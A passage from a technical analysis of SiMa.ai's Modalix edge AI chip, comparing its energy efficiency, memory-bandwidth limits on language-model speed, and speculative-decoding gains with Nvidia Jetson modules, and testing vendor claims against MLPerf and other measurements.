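Main memory doesn't fit into such a timetable, because its response time varies. In the patent, a separate controller handles these transfers, and the tiles receive their instructions for a block of work only after its data has arrived. In SiMa.ai's marketing, however, *OUR TECHNOLOGY* claims that all data movement is precisely scheduled in advance, including external memory, and the launch announcement promised that each layer's data would always arrive on time. The compiler can start a transfer early,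 but it can't make the memory faster. This isn't a problem in the vision layer above, where reading the weights takes less than half a microsecond and the arithmetic takes 38 microseconds. In the language-model layer, the fetch takes far longer than the arithmetic, so starting it early can't prevent a wait.

Kuldeep reported that the development kit reserves 16 GB of main memory for the accelerator, which is useful because Linux can't give that memory to other programs. Kuldeep concluded from this that the accelerator doesn't compete with other programs for bandwidth, but that is doubtful. The reserved memory and the memory Linux uses are parts of the same 32 GB and share a connection, so a program that moves a lot of data could still slow the accelerator down unless SiMa.ai reserves some of the memory channels for the accelerator.

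### What a GPU does instead

A GPU does much of this scheduling while the program runs. It keeps many groups of calculations ready, and when one has to wait for data, the hardware switches to another. This keeps the chip busy during unpredicted delays and lets a program take a different path for each input. The chip therefore needs large stores for the half-finished work of all the waiting groups, plus caches that keep recently used data in case the program needs it again. Timing also becomes harder to predict. GPU programmers plan a good deal of data movement in advance too, so the difference is one of degree.

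This flexibility used to take far more energy than the arithmetic itself. According to slides from a talk at MLSys, a machine-learning systems conference, a GPU uses 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its numbers, 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. But newer Nvidia GPUs have instructions that multiply small matrices at once. The arithmetic in an 8-bit version takes 160 picojoules, so the same 30 picojoules make up only 16 percent of the total.

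If those proportions hold for Orin, removing all the instruction overhead would save only about a sixth of the energy spent on matrix multiplication. A claim such as "twice the performance at a fifth of the power" would require much larger savings, presumably from less memory traffic and less general-purpose circuitry. Some of the advantage may also come from manufacturing rather than design. Orin is an 8-nanometer chip, and TSMC's 6-nanometer process is probably more efficient, although manufacturers' process names aren't strictly comparable. Nvidia can close that part of the gap by moving to a newer process.

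### Models the designers did not foresee

SiMa.ai put ordinary Arm cores and a programmable vision unit next to the accelerator to handle the unknown workloads that Prasad wrote about.

This works as long as a new model consists mostly of supported operations, because rerunning the compiler is enough to handle a new arrangement of them. *Model compatibility* lists 62 operations, many with restrictions. One of them, GridSample, reads values at calculated points between the pixels of an image. Some self-driving models use it to merge several cameras into a view from above. That requires sampling in two dimensions, but SiMa.ai's compiler supports GridSample only along the width of the image. Another operation, Gather, looks up entries in a table, and the compiler has to know in advance which entries. A model that picks its weights based on the input would not meet that requirement.

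If the accelerator lacks an operation, the Arm cores may be able to run it, according to SiMa.ai's *ONNX Operators Support List*. The accelerator then passes its intermediate results to the much slower cores and may sit idle until they finish. But the same list rules out any model containing arrays whose size changes while the model runs. A timetable can't include a transfer of unknown length. A GPU handles such arrays more easily, and programmers can use CUDA to write operations that Nvidia hasn't supplied.

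SiMa.ai can add to the list by extending its compiler. The April 2026 release added LFM2, a family of small language models that Liquid AI had published about nine months earlier. A customer who wanted LFM2 on a robot before then would have had to adapt the model to the chip, choose another model or wait.

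## Checking the energy-efficiency claims against measurements

On its home page, *Scaling Physical AI*, SiMa.ai advertises "10X the performance per watt" without naming the product used for comparison. Performance per watt is the work a chip does each second, such as processing images, divided by the power it draws. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that processes 300 images a second at 10 watts handles 30 images per joule. If Modalix did that, the claim would be true in comparison with any competing chip that handled 3 images per joule.

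Koetsier reported Rangasayee's claim of twice the Jetson Orin's performance at a fifth of the power, which works out to the same tenfold advantage in performance per watt (2 ÷ 1/5 = 10). This version is easier to check because Rangasayee named a rival product and gave separate figures for speed and power.

SiMa.ai was already claiming a tenfold advantage for its first chip, before Modalix, when it promised "10x better performance at the lowest power" in the April 2023 press release *SiMa.ai Delivers Unrivaled Performance and Power*. In *SiMa.ai Begins Sampling of MLSoC Modalix* (2025), the company said the new chip's performance per watt was "consistently more than 10X compared to alternatives". Hart gives a narrower version from September 2026, covering only "multimodal physical AI workloads". The claimed ratio stayed at ten over those three years even though SiMa.ai replaced its chip and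 both the popular models and Nvidia's products changed, so it is probably a slogan rather than a measurement.

### How MLPerf measures energy

MLPerf, the benchmark SiMa.ai entered in 2023, is run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies test their own systems and then review one another's results. In the "closed" division, everyone has to run the same model, and according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, the version on each chip must keep at least 99 percent of the original's accuracy. For ResNet-50, a model that names the main object in a small picture, the original is right 76.46 percent of the time, so a submitted version has to reach about 75.7 percent. Without that minimum, a company could gain speed by rounding the model's weights more coarsely, even if the model then gave more wrong answers.

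In the single-stream test, the benchmark software sends one image, waits for the answer and then sends the next, much as a robot with one camera would. In the multi-stream test, it sends eight images at once. A meter at the wall socket records the average power of the entire system during the run. Multiplying that power by the time per query gives the energy per query, so a system that draws 12 watts and answers in 1.5 milliseconds uses 18 millijoules. MLCommons doesn't check any other power figure, such as a chip's rated wattage.

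Measuring power at the wall makes it hard to leave out any component's consumption, but it works poorly for small devices. Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) explain in *MLPerf Power* that adapters rated below 75 watts draw current in sharp peaks, which makes the meter less accurate. The reading also includes power used by parts that don't help run the model, such as a Wi-Fi transceiver that the tester can't switch off. At around 10 watts, a bare circuit board therefore has an advantage over a fully equipped computer, regardless of which chip is more efficient.

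### What the first chip achieved

In April 2023, SiMa.ai's first chip used 15.29 millijoules per image in the single-stream ResNet-50 test, while Nvidia's AGX Orin used 22.19, according to *SiMa.ai Wins MLPerf™ Closed Edge ResNet50 Benchmark Against Industry ML Leader* (Hegde, 2023). SiMa.ai's chip therefore processed 65 images per joule, 1.45 times as many as the AGX Orin, which processed 45. Hegde ran engineering at SiMa.ai, but MLCommons verified both results.

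Nearly all of the advantage came from speed. SiMa.ai's chip needed 1.2 milliseconds per image. *Benchmark Comparison*, by the car-chip maker Mobileye, gives 1.64 milliseconds for the AGX Orin in MaxQ, the energy-saving mode Nvidia used for its entry. Dividing energy by time gives about 12.7 watts for SiMa.ai's system and 13.5 for Nvidia's. These figures are approximate because MLPerf reports the time that 90 percent of queries stay under, not the average, but they put SiMa.ai's power use far above a fifth of Nvidia's.

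Mobileye also lists a time of 0.64 milliseconds for the Orin without its energy-saving limits, about half what SiMa.ai's chip took. So Hegde's claim that SiMa.ai also won on latency holds only against an Orin that Nvidia had slowed to save energy. The energy result was still respectable for a startup's first chip, made on an older process than Orin's.

SiMa.ai entered the same chip twice more. *SiMa.ai Surpasses the Industry ML Leader Again* (2023) reported that the company's single-stream efficiency had improved by 20 percent in five months and that it now led Nvidia by up to 85 percent in the multi-stream test. *Breaking New Ground* (Bitorff, 2023) credited the improvement to better software, including a compiler that moved data less. The 85 percent lead was over the "newest Jetson NX", presumably the Orin NX. Because both the test and the Nvidia module had changed since April, the rise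 from 1.45 to 1.85 does not show how far SiMa.ai had pulled ahead of any one rival.

*SiMa.ai secures best-in-class MLPerf benchmark results for three consecutive submissions* (Nakum, March 2024) reported further gains of 7 to 16 percent and a twofold multi-stream lead over an unnamed "nearest competitor". The two software updates together made the chip about 1.4 times as efficient in the single-stream test on unchanged hardware, so a comparison between chips can evidently go out of date within a year.

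### What anyone has measured on Modalix

There appears to be no MLPerf result for Modalix, nor any independent measurement of its performance per watt. SiMa.ai made its three known submissions before it announced the chip, although Bitorff had promised that the company would keep taking part with future generations. Nvidia has continued to submit results. Daws (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1* that Thor cut the running time of a test for AI agents by a factor of 6.4, but this is a measure of speed, not energy use.

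The best evidence for Modalix is SiMa.ai's own study, *SiMa Modalix* (Olsen, 2025). It reports that the chip ran YOLOv8n, a small object detector, at 102 frames per second per watt, 3.7 times the efficiency of the Orin NX. The test covered the whole process, from decoding 16 video streams to detecting objects and re-encoding the video. Olsen gives a rate of 45 frames per second for each stream, which works out to 720 frames per second in total and a power draw of about 7 watts.

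| Date | Chip and test | Rival | Advantage in performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | First chip, ResNet-50, one image at a time (MLPerf) | AGX Orin | 1.45 |
| September 2023 | First chip, ResNet-50, eight at a time (MLPerf) | Orin NX | up to 1.85 |
| March 2024 | First chip, ResNet-50, eight at a time (MLPerf) | Not named | about 2 |
| October 2025 | Modalix, YOLOv8n, 16 video streams (SiMa.ai's own test) | Orin NX | 3.7 |

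Olsen's figures are hard to reconcile with Rangasayee's. An Orin with half the speed and five times the power would process 360 frames a second at 35 watts, or about 10 frames a second per watt. But if 102 is 3.7 times the Orin NX's result, the Orin NX processes almost 28 frames a second per watt. Rangasayee may have been referring to a different Orin or a different model.

Even the 3.7 may be too high. Olsen doesn't give the Orin's power mode or say where SiMa.ai measured the power. YOLOv8n also suits Modalix, because its roughly 3 million weights should fit in on-chip memory. Olsen's other headline figure, 1,414 frames a second or five times the speed of the Orin NX, is weaker evidence still, since it compares SiMa.ai's own result with one that Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv8, obtained separately for the Nvidia module.

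SiMa.ai published more power figures in November 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *SiMa.ai Palette 3.0 promises up to 3.5x faster on-device LLMs* that Modalix drew about 7.5 watts while running a language model, which supports the claim of under 10 watts. But SiMa.ai compared two ways of generating text on the same chip, under what it called favorable conditions, so the test doesn't show how Modalix's efficiency compares with Nvidia's.

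Apex Compute, a startup developing a rival chip, says Modalix runs language models 2.4 times as fast as the Orin Nano. At that speed, Modalix would be ten times as efficient only if the Orin Nano drew 4.2 times as much power, or 31 watts if Modalix draws 7.5. That is more than the 25-watt maximum NVIDIA lists for the Orin Nano. This check is rough because Apex combined tests of different models to get its ratio.

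An independent test of another specialized chip also found an efficiency advantage much closer to 1.45 times than to 10 times. Dubinsky (2026), in *YOLO26 at ~5 W*, compared a Jetson Orin Nano with accelerators from Hailo, an Israeli chip maker, each attached to a Raspberry Pi computer. On the smallest version of the YOLO26 detector, the Hailo-8 system ran at 84 frames a second on 4.8 watts, and the Jetson ran at 57 on 4.6 watts. On a medium version, the Hailo-8 system ran at 27 frames a second on 4.4 watts, and the Jetson ran at 18 on 5.3 watts. Hailo's advantage in frames per watt was therefore 1.4 to 1.8 times, but the Jetson was more accurate at both sizes. Dubinsky had to use a larger Orin configured to behave like a Nano, and took the Hailo chip's power from its data sheet.

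### Could the true figure be ten?

SiMa.ai has a reasonable case that Modalix should far exceed its predecessor's lead of 1.45. The first chip was ahead despite its older manufacturing process, and Modalix uses a much newer one. Tschand and colleagues found that energy efficiency rose fourfold across successive versions of one line of AI chips with comparable software. If Modalix improved by as much, the leads of 1.45 and 1.85 would become 5.8 and 7.4. Some favorable workload might then reach ten, though SiMa.ai's own measurement of 3.7 suggests that an ordinary vision model doesn't.

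*The Silicon Behind Physical AI* also repeats the company's complaint that competing products leave part of the application to other hardware. This is a good argument against add-on accelerators. In Dubinsky's test of the smaller Hailo-8L, the accelerator used 1.5 of the system's 3.9 watts and the Raspberry Pi used the rest. But the complaint is a poor argument against Jetson, which has its own processor cores and video circuits.

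The claim is hardest to refute for multimodal models, because nobody seems to have published a side-by-side energy test on them. The efficiency ratio between two companies' chips is also least stable for these models. Tschand and colleagues found that efficiency on ResNet-50 had almost stopped improving, which suggests that both companies had tuned their software for it thoroughly by 2023. On two newer language models, efficiency improved more than a hundredfold in about a year. One company could easily be ten times as efficient as the other on a new model for a few months, until the other had optimized its software.

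Getting from 3.7 to ten takes another factor of 2.7, and the choice of test conditions can account for most of it. One example is batch size, the number of images a chip processes together. SiMa.ai's first chip took 1.2 milliseconds to process one image but only 3.7 milliseconds to process eight, which made it 2.6 times as fast per image in a batch. Comparing one chip running batches of eight with another processing single images would give a badly skewed result. Many machines also can't wait for a batch to fill. With one camera at 30 frames a second, the eighth image arrives 233 milliseconds after the first, and a car at 100 kilometers an hour travels 6.5 meters in that time.

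Shorter number formats also save energy. In the results Tschand and colleagues examined, all of which met MLPerf's accuracy targets, they allowed up to 70 percent more work per joule. Nobody enforces those targets outside a benchmark. When Dubinsky switched the Jetson from 16-bit to mostly 8-bit numbers, the medium model ran a third faster, but its accuracy score fell from 0.524 to 0.468. A fair test might therefore have to leave one chip on a slower format to keep accuracy comparable.

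Nvidia's power modes can distort measured efficiency. Dubinsky's Jetson drew about 5 watts in its 7-watt mode. In the default 15-watt mode it drew about 7 watts and ran the larger models roughly twice as fast, so it did about 1.5 times as much work per watt. Testing a Jetson only at its lowest setting can therefore make it look less efficient than it is. Dividing its speed in the default mode by the labeled 15 watts, instead of the 7 it drew, would halve its apparent efficiency.

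The two companies' power figures also cover different parts. *Modalix MLSoC Product Brief v1.3* (2026) gives "under 10 watts" for SiMa.ai's chip, whereas Nvidia's ranges are for whole modules, including memory. *Modalix SoM Product Brief V3* (2026) lists an input of 5 to 20 volts for SiMa.ai's own module but no wattage. If the 7 watts in Olsen's test were for the chip alone, and the memory and voltage converters added 2 more, the advantage over the Orin NX would shrink from a factor of 3.7 to 2.9.

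In August 2026 Nvidia announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2, which has 78 TOPS and twice the inference performance of the original, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Jetson Orin Nano 2 robotics computer for entry-level Edge AI*. Demaitre (2026) reported in *Jetson Orin Nano 2 doubles inference performance for robotics on the edge* that it also draws less power. If Nvidia's figures hold up, even a true tenfold efficiency lead for SiMa.ai over the old Orin Nano would be less than fivefold over the new one.

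### A test a buyer can run

A robot or drone maker can settle the question for its own product with one module of each kind and a power meter. It should convert the model it plans to ship for each module, then score both versions on the same labeled images, preferably from its own cameras. MLPerf's threshold of 99 percent of the original model's accuracy is sensible. If a version falls short, the maker should use a number format with more bits and accept the higher power use.

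Both modules should then process the same recorded video at the frame rate the product needs, such as 30 frames a second, without dropping any. A test at top speed would measure capacity the product never uses and make idle power seem less important than it is. If 3 of the 7 watts in SiMa.ai's 720-frame test were idle power (an invented figure), Modalix would still draw about 3.2 watts at 30 frames a second. Its performance would fall from 102 frames per second per watt to about 9. The Nvidia module would also lose efficiency, but the loss could be larger or smaller, so the buyer has to measure it. The buyer should test every Nvidia power mode that sustains the frame rate and use the lowest power reading for the comparison.

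The right place to measure power is the module's power input, because a reading there excludes the adapter and the rest of the board. Modalix shares a connector with the smaller Orins, so one carrier board can serve for both. Measuring at the input is also safer than trusting each device's built-in sensors, since the Raspberry Pi's sensor in Dubinsky's test missed the Hailo chip's power draw entirely.

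The run has to last until the temperature stops rising, because a hot chip leaks more current and may slow down to avoid overheating. MLPerf's 60-second minimum for a single-stream run is too short. A 200-gram aluminum heat sink takes about 180 joules to warm by one degree, so a 10-watt module would heat it by about 3 degrees in a minute. A practical rule is to run the modules in the product's actual enclosure until the temperature changes by less than one degree in ten minutes, then average the power over the next ten minutes.

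At equal frame rates, the ratio of the two power readings is the ratio of performance per watt. The small drone from earlier has a 100 watt-hour battery and motors that draw 200 watts, so its flight time in minutes is 6,000 ÷ (200 + the computer's watts). This example assumes the Orin module needs 20 watts for the job.

| Computer | Power | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Orin module | 20 W | 27 min 16 s |
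| Modalix, if 1.45 times as efficient | 13.8 W | 28 min 4 s |
| Modalix, if 3.7 times as efficient | 5.4 W | 29 min 13 s |
| Modalix, if 10 times as efficient | 2 W | 29 min 42 s |

Raising SiMa.ai's efficiency advantage from the measured 3.7 times to the advertised ten times would add only 29 seconds of flight time, because the motors use nearly all the energy either way. The difference matters far more in a stationary device. A camera with the same battery and 2 watts of other electronics would run for 4.5 hours with the Orin module, 13.5 hours with a chip 3.7 times as efficient, and 25 hours with one ten times as efficient.

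## Estimating how fast the chip runs a language model

Because a chip normally has to read all of a language model's weights for each token, the speed of its main memory caps the speed of the text, however many TOPS it has:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A buyer can work out this ceiling from a product brief. *Modalix System on Module (SoM)* lists a memory connection of 128 lines, each carrying 6,400 megabits a second. For a model with 9 billion weights, stored in 4 bits each, the sum is:

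- 128 × 6,400 megabits ÷ 8 = 102.4 gigabytes (GB) a second
- 9 billion weights × half a byte = 4.5 GB
- 102.4 ÷ 4.5 = about 23 tokens a second

The arithmetic takes much less time than reading the weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 18 billion operations. The accelerator could finish these in 0.36 milliseconds at its peak of 50 TOPS, while reading the weights takes 44 milliseconds. The multipliers would be idle more than 99 percent of the time, and doubling their number would not speed up the text.

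### What Modalix achieves

SiMa.ai measured 11.98 tokens a second on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B model when it tested version 3.0 of its Palette software in November 2026. That is 53 percent of the ceiling if the model used 4-bit weights. Popa, who reported the test, doesn't give the weight format, and SiMa.ai also uses 8-bit weights, as in *Qwen3.5-4B INT8*, a smaller model from the same family compiled for Modalix.

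But 8-bit weights would hardly fit the measured speed. The 9-billion-weight model would take 9 GB, and the ceiling would be 11.4 tokens a second, less than SiMa.ai measured. The true ceiling is a little higher because a chip doesn't read all the weights for each token. For example, it needs only one row of the table that turns tokens into numbers. If a tenth of the weights went unread, the 8-bit ceiling would rise to 12.6 tokens a second, and Modalix would have to use 95 percent of its memory's theoretical speed to match the measurement.

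The chip falls far short of that on other models. SiMa.ai publishes compiled models and their speeds on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They include *LFM2.5-VL-450M-a16w4*, *Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct-GPTQ-a16w4*, *LFM2-2.6B-a16w4* and *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-GPTQ-a16w4*, where "w4" stands for 4-bit weights. Multiplying each model's speed by the size of its weights gives the rate at which the chip must have read those weights.

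| Model on Modalix | Weights at 4 bits | Tokens per second | Implied reading rate | Share of 102.4 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-VL, 450 million weights | 0.225 GB | 221 | 50 GB/s | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 1.0 GB | 48.6 | 49 GB/s | 47% |
| LFM2, 2.6 billion | 1.3 GB | 38.4 | 50 GB/s | 49% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 14.6 | 51 GB/s | 50% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion, if 4-bit | 4.5 GB | 12.0 | 54 GB/s | 53% |

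The reading rate barely changes across the models in the table, even though the largest is 20 times the size of the smallest. The 9-billion-weight result fits this pattern if each weight takes 4 bits, so SiMa.ai almost certainly used 4-bit weights. Based on the table, a buyer can estimate tokens per second on Modalix as about 50 divided by the size of the weights in gigabytes, which is a more useful guide than the ceiling.

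Using half the theoretical bandwidth is not unusual. hipfire, a program for running language models on AMD graphics cards, runs a 4.44 GB version of Qwen3.5 9B at 45 tokens a second on a card with 448 GB/s of bandwidth, and at 138 on a card with 960 GB/s. Those speeds correspond to 45 and 64 percent of the cards' bandwidth. If SiMa.ai's software also reached 64 percent, the 9-billion-weight model would run at 14 to 15 tokens a second.

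The chip generates text somewhat more slowly in long conversations. It stores intermediate results for every earlier token and has to read them to generate each new one, which is partly why the 7-billion-weight model drops from 14.63 tokens a second at a length of 128 tokens to 13.10 at 1,024.

The ceiling is higher for mixture-of-experts models, because they use only a few of their many groups of weights for each token. Classmethod's *I compared three types of speculative decoding* estimates that an ordinary model with 30 billion 4-bit weights could reach about 18 tokens a second on an Nvidia desktop computer with 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size that uses 3 billion weights per token reads only a tenth as much data. Palette 3.0 supports one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which uses about 3.6 billion of its 21 billion weights per token. By the rule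 of thumb, it should produce around 28 tokens a second on Modalix. All 21 billion weights still have to fit in memory, and at 4 bits they take at least 10.5 GB, so the customer needs a module with 16 or 32 GB. SiMa.ai sells the 32 GB version only by special order.

### The same sum for Jetson

Nvidia's specifications give the bandwidth of each Jetson module, so the same division works for them.

| Module | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling for 9 billion 4-bit weights |
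|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, 4 GB | 51 GB/s | does not fit |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 23 tokens/s |
| Jetson Orin NX | 102 GB/s | 23 tokens/s |
| SiMa.ai Modalix | 102 GB/s | 23 tokens/s |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 205 GB/s | 46 tokens/s |
| Jetson Thor | 273 GB/s | 61 tokens/s |

Modalix has the same maximum speed as the Orin NX and the 8 GB Orin Nano, the two modules it can physically replace. No accelerator design can raise that maximum as long as the chip reads all the weights for every token. Modalix could still be faster in practice by using more of its memory bandwidth, but it already uses half, so using all of it would only double the speed.

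This makes Apex Compute's finding that Modalix ran language models 2.4 times as fast as the Orin Nano look rather high. The 8 GB Orin Nano originally had only 68 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which Nvidia later raised through a software update. If Apex used figures from before the update, the difference in bandwidth would explain a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.6 would have to come from better use of the memory or the mismatch between the models. Against an updated Orin Nano, a ratio of 2.4 would mean that Nvidia's module used barely a fifth of its bandwidth.

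SiMa.ai has more room to outperform its rivals on energy use. If we assume that an Orin NX also produces 12 tokens a second but draws 15 to 25 watts, Modalix at 7.5 watts would use 30 to 50 percent as much energy per token. The AGX Orin is harder to beat because it can generate tokens twice as fast as Modalix. It would match Modalix's energy per token if it drew 15 watts, the bottom of its power range.

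Buyers can apply the same calculation to Nvidia's new Orin Nano 2. Its 78 TOPS will do little to speed up a language model that answers one person at a time unless the module's memory is faster too.

### Drafting and checking

Speculative decoding speeds up the model without faster memory by generating several tokens each time the chip reads the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass.

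Suppose the text so far is "The robot stopped because a" and the draft model generates "person walked into the." The main model reads its weights once and computes its own word for each position. Its words match "person," "walked" and "into," but its fourth word is "its" instead of "the." The software keeps the three matching words, replaces "the" with "its" and starts the next draft from there. One reading of the weights has produced four words instead of one. The text is the same as it would have been without a draft, because every word kept is the one the main model would have generated. If the first drafted word is wrong, the pass still produces one correct word.

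Checking several tokens takes more arithmetic, but it uses multipliers that would otherwise be idle. SiMa.ai's 7-billion-weight model processes a 256-token prompt in 0.49 seconds, or about 1.9 milliseconds per token. A model with 9 billion weights would take about 2.5 milliseconds per token, so checking 16 tokens would take about 40 milliseconds. That is less than the 83 milliseconds Modalix normally takes to generate one token.

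The gain depends mainly on how often the draft is right. Let a be the chance that the main model accepts a drafted token when it has accepted all those before it, and let k be the number of tokens drafted. The main model always supplies one token of its own. The first drafted token survives with probability a, the second only if both are right, with probability a², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

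1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

| Chance of acceptance (a) | Tokens per pass, 4 drafted | Tokens per pass, 15 drafted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.1 |

Longer drafts pay off only when the guesses are good. At 0.6, drafting 15 tokens instead of 4 adds almost nothing, because the main model has usually rejected something by the third. NVIDIA accordingly advises developers who need quick answers to lengthen the draft only while the extra accepted tokens justify the cost. (The formula assumes that every token is equally easy to guess, which isn't true of real text.)

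Drafting also takes time, so the speedup is smaller than the number of tokens per pass. In an example from NVIDIA, a pass that yields three tokens takes 250 milliseconds, while an ordinary pass takes 200. Three ordinary passes would take 600 milliseconds, so drafting makes generation 2.4 times as fast.

Palette 3.0 supports three drafting methods. EAGLE-3 adds a small network that uses the main model's internal results to predict tokens one at a time. DFlash predicts a block of tokens at once, which saves time on long drafts. Multi-token prediction, which SiMa.ai supports for Google's Gemma 4, uses parts that the model's developer trained to predict several tokens ahead.

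### The Palette 3.0 results

SiMa.ai got its best result with DFlash on Qwen3.5 9B, which went from 11.98 to 41.75 tokens a second, 3.49 times as fast. Power stayed at about 7.5 watts, so the energy per token fell from 0.627 to 0.182 joules. A 100-token answer would take 2.4 seconds and 18 joules instead of 8.3 seconds and 63 joules. The new speed can be well above the ceiling of 23 tokens a second because the ceiling applies only if the chip reads the weights again for every token.

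SiMa.ai tested four models, and the gains ranged from 2.21 to 3.49 times. These gains are plausible because they fall between two other published results. LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026) reports that DFlash ran a far larger Qwen3.5 model at more than 4.3 times the ordinary speed, on eight of Nvidia's data-center chips with a single user. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, got 1.72 times from an EAGLE-3 draft it had trained within days of the release of Gemma 4's 31-billion-weight version.

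The prompts probably account for much of SiMa.ai's gain. The company used five fixed prompts, including a mathematical proof and a Python script, and said it wanted to measure the gains under favorable conditions. Code and proofs are easy to guess because they repeat names and follow strict patterns. LMSYS also used a coding test. vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running language models, found in experiments on AMD chips that the effect varied with the workload, the draft model and the length of the draft.

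The formula gives a rough estimate of how much speed a buyer could lose on less predictable text. If drafting and checking add 25 percent to the time each pass takes, as in Nvidia's example, a 3.49-fold speedup requires about 4.4 tokens per pass. With 15 drafted tokens, that means each has about a 0.78 chance of being accepted. At a chance of 0.6, the same system would produce 24 tokens a second, only twice the speed of ordinary decoding. A robot maker should therefore measure the speed with its own prompts and the exact model it plans to ship, since each main model needs a draft model that suits it.

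### Why the car assistant gained less

SiMa.ai's other test, of an in-car assistant, was closer to a real product. The assistant had to turn remarks such as "I'm cold" into a single correct command for the car, and it did so in all 900 measured requests. Speculative decoding made the requests 1.35 to 2.06 times as fast. The perfect score is good evidence that the new software doesn't corrupt the model's output, but weaker evidence of how well the assistant would handle real drivers' requests, which may be vaguer than SiMa.ai's.

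The gain was smaller because speculative decoding speeds up only the writing. Before the model can write anything, it has to process the prompt, which in a car probably includes a list of everything the assistant can control as well as the driver's words. If P is the time spent on the prompt, G the normal writing time and s the gain in writing speed, then

overall gain = (P + G) ÷ (P + G/s)

Combining SiMa.ai's figures for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a hypothetical 15-token command gives gains similar to those in the test. The table uses an assumed 3.49 times the original text-generation speed.

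| Prompt length | Reading the prompt | Writing, before | Writing, after | Total, before | Total, after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 0.49 s | 1.04 s | 0.30 s | 1.53 s | 0.79 s | 1.94 |
| 1,024 tokens | 2.15 s | 1.15 s | 0.33 s | 3.30 s | 2.48 s | 1.33 |

With the longer prompt, the assistant would be only about 1.5 times as fast even if it wrote its answer instantly, and the driver would still wait more than two seconds. Shortening the prompt would help more than a better draft model. A developer may also be able to process the fixed part of the prompt once, when the car starts, and reuse the stored result for every request.

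Reading a prompt depends much more on arithmetic than writing a response does, because the chip can use each weight it fetches for many tokens. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 trillion operations to read 1,024 tokens. Modalix has so far done this in 2.15 seconds, which is equivalent to only 6.7 TOPS, or 13 percent of the chip's peak. Better software could presumably improve this.

### Nvidia's customers can do the same

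Speculative decoding is a published method, and it doesn't give SiMa.ai a lasting lead over Nvidia. *Speculative Decoding*, a guide to Nvidia's software for running language models on devices, lists EAGLE-3 draft models for several language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Nvidia also says the Chinese company ThunderSoft is using this software for in-car assistants on an automotive version of Orin.

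Comparing Modalix's 41.75 tokens a second with an Orin's ordinary speed would therefore be misleading. If an Orin NX also reached half its ceiling and sped up by a factor of 3.49, it would produce about 40 tokens a second.

SiMa.ai still had to do substantial engineering to get this far. Ruiz y Mesa, Korol and colleagues (2026), a team from Dresden University of Technology and the chip maker NXP, say that one of the two main obstacles to speculative decoding on small devices is making it work with compiler-based software. SiMa.ai's compiler plans everything in advance, but nobody knows beforehand how many guesses the main model will accept. Fixing the number of guesses per pass probably avoids this problem, since the amount of work then stays the same even though the number of useful tokens varies.

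### What the speeds allow in a robot

Twelve tokens a second is already fast enough for a robot that talks. People speak about 150 words a minute, or between 3 and 4 tokens a second, so the model would generate each sentence long before the robot finished saying it. The pause before the first word matters more, and SiMa.ai gives it as 0.20 seconds for *gemma-4-E4B-it*, a version of Gemma 4 for small devices, with one image and a short question.

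Controlling a robot's movements requires a faster model than holding a conversation does. Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and produces motor movements. Some of these models write each movement as a series of tokens, often seven for a robot arm. At 12 tokens a second, a 9-billion-weight model would need 0.58 seconds for each small movement, which is too slow for smooth control.

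A smaller model can keep up, but speculative decoding helps it little. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a drone controller that needs only one token per decision. On a Jetson AGX Orin, each decision took 50.65 milliseconds, which allows almost 20 a second. Processing the image and the instruction took 47.8 of those milliseconds, so generating tokens faster could have saved less than 3. When the model also described the scene in two or three sentences, it managed only about 6 answers a second, so its developers ran the steering at full speed and made the descriptions a slower background task.

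The closest figure for Modalix comes from LFM2.5-VL, the smallest model in the first table, which takes 0.11 seconds to produce its first token from an image. That would allow about nine decisions a second, and a delivery robot moving at 1.5 meters a second would travel 17 centimeters between them. The comparison with the AGX Orin is loose, because the models differ and LFM2.5-VL isn't a robot controller.

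Larger control models run slowly, but they compensate by planning a batch of movements in each run. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) gives times for 19 configurations on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor and compares them with the pace of LIBERO, a simulated test in which a robot arm makes one movement every 50 milliseconds. Nobody seems to have published such measurements for Modalix, so the last two columns below are estimates. They assume that memory bandwidth alone determines speed, and multiply Thor's times by 2.67, the ratio of Thor's bandwidth to Modalix's.

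| Control model | One run on Thor | Movements per run | Thor, per movement | One run on Modalix (estimate) | Modalix, per movement (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 77 ms | 30 | 2.6 ms | 0.20 s | 7 ms |
| GR00T N1.7 | 119 ms | 16 | 7.4 ms | 0.32 s | 20 ms |
| π0.5 | 405 ms | 50 | 8.1 ms | 1.08 s | 22 ms |
| NORA-1.5 | 405 ms | 5 | 81 ms | 1.08 s | 216 ms |

*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) gives some support to the assumption about memory. It reports that memory limits every stage of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on Thor, while arithmetic limits the image and language stages on GPUs with faster memory. But Modalix has far less computing power than Thor, so arithmetic might limit stages on Modalix that it doesn't limit on Thor, and the estimated times would then be too low. Storing the weights in fewer bits would shorten the times but might make the movements less precise.

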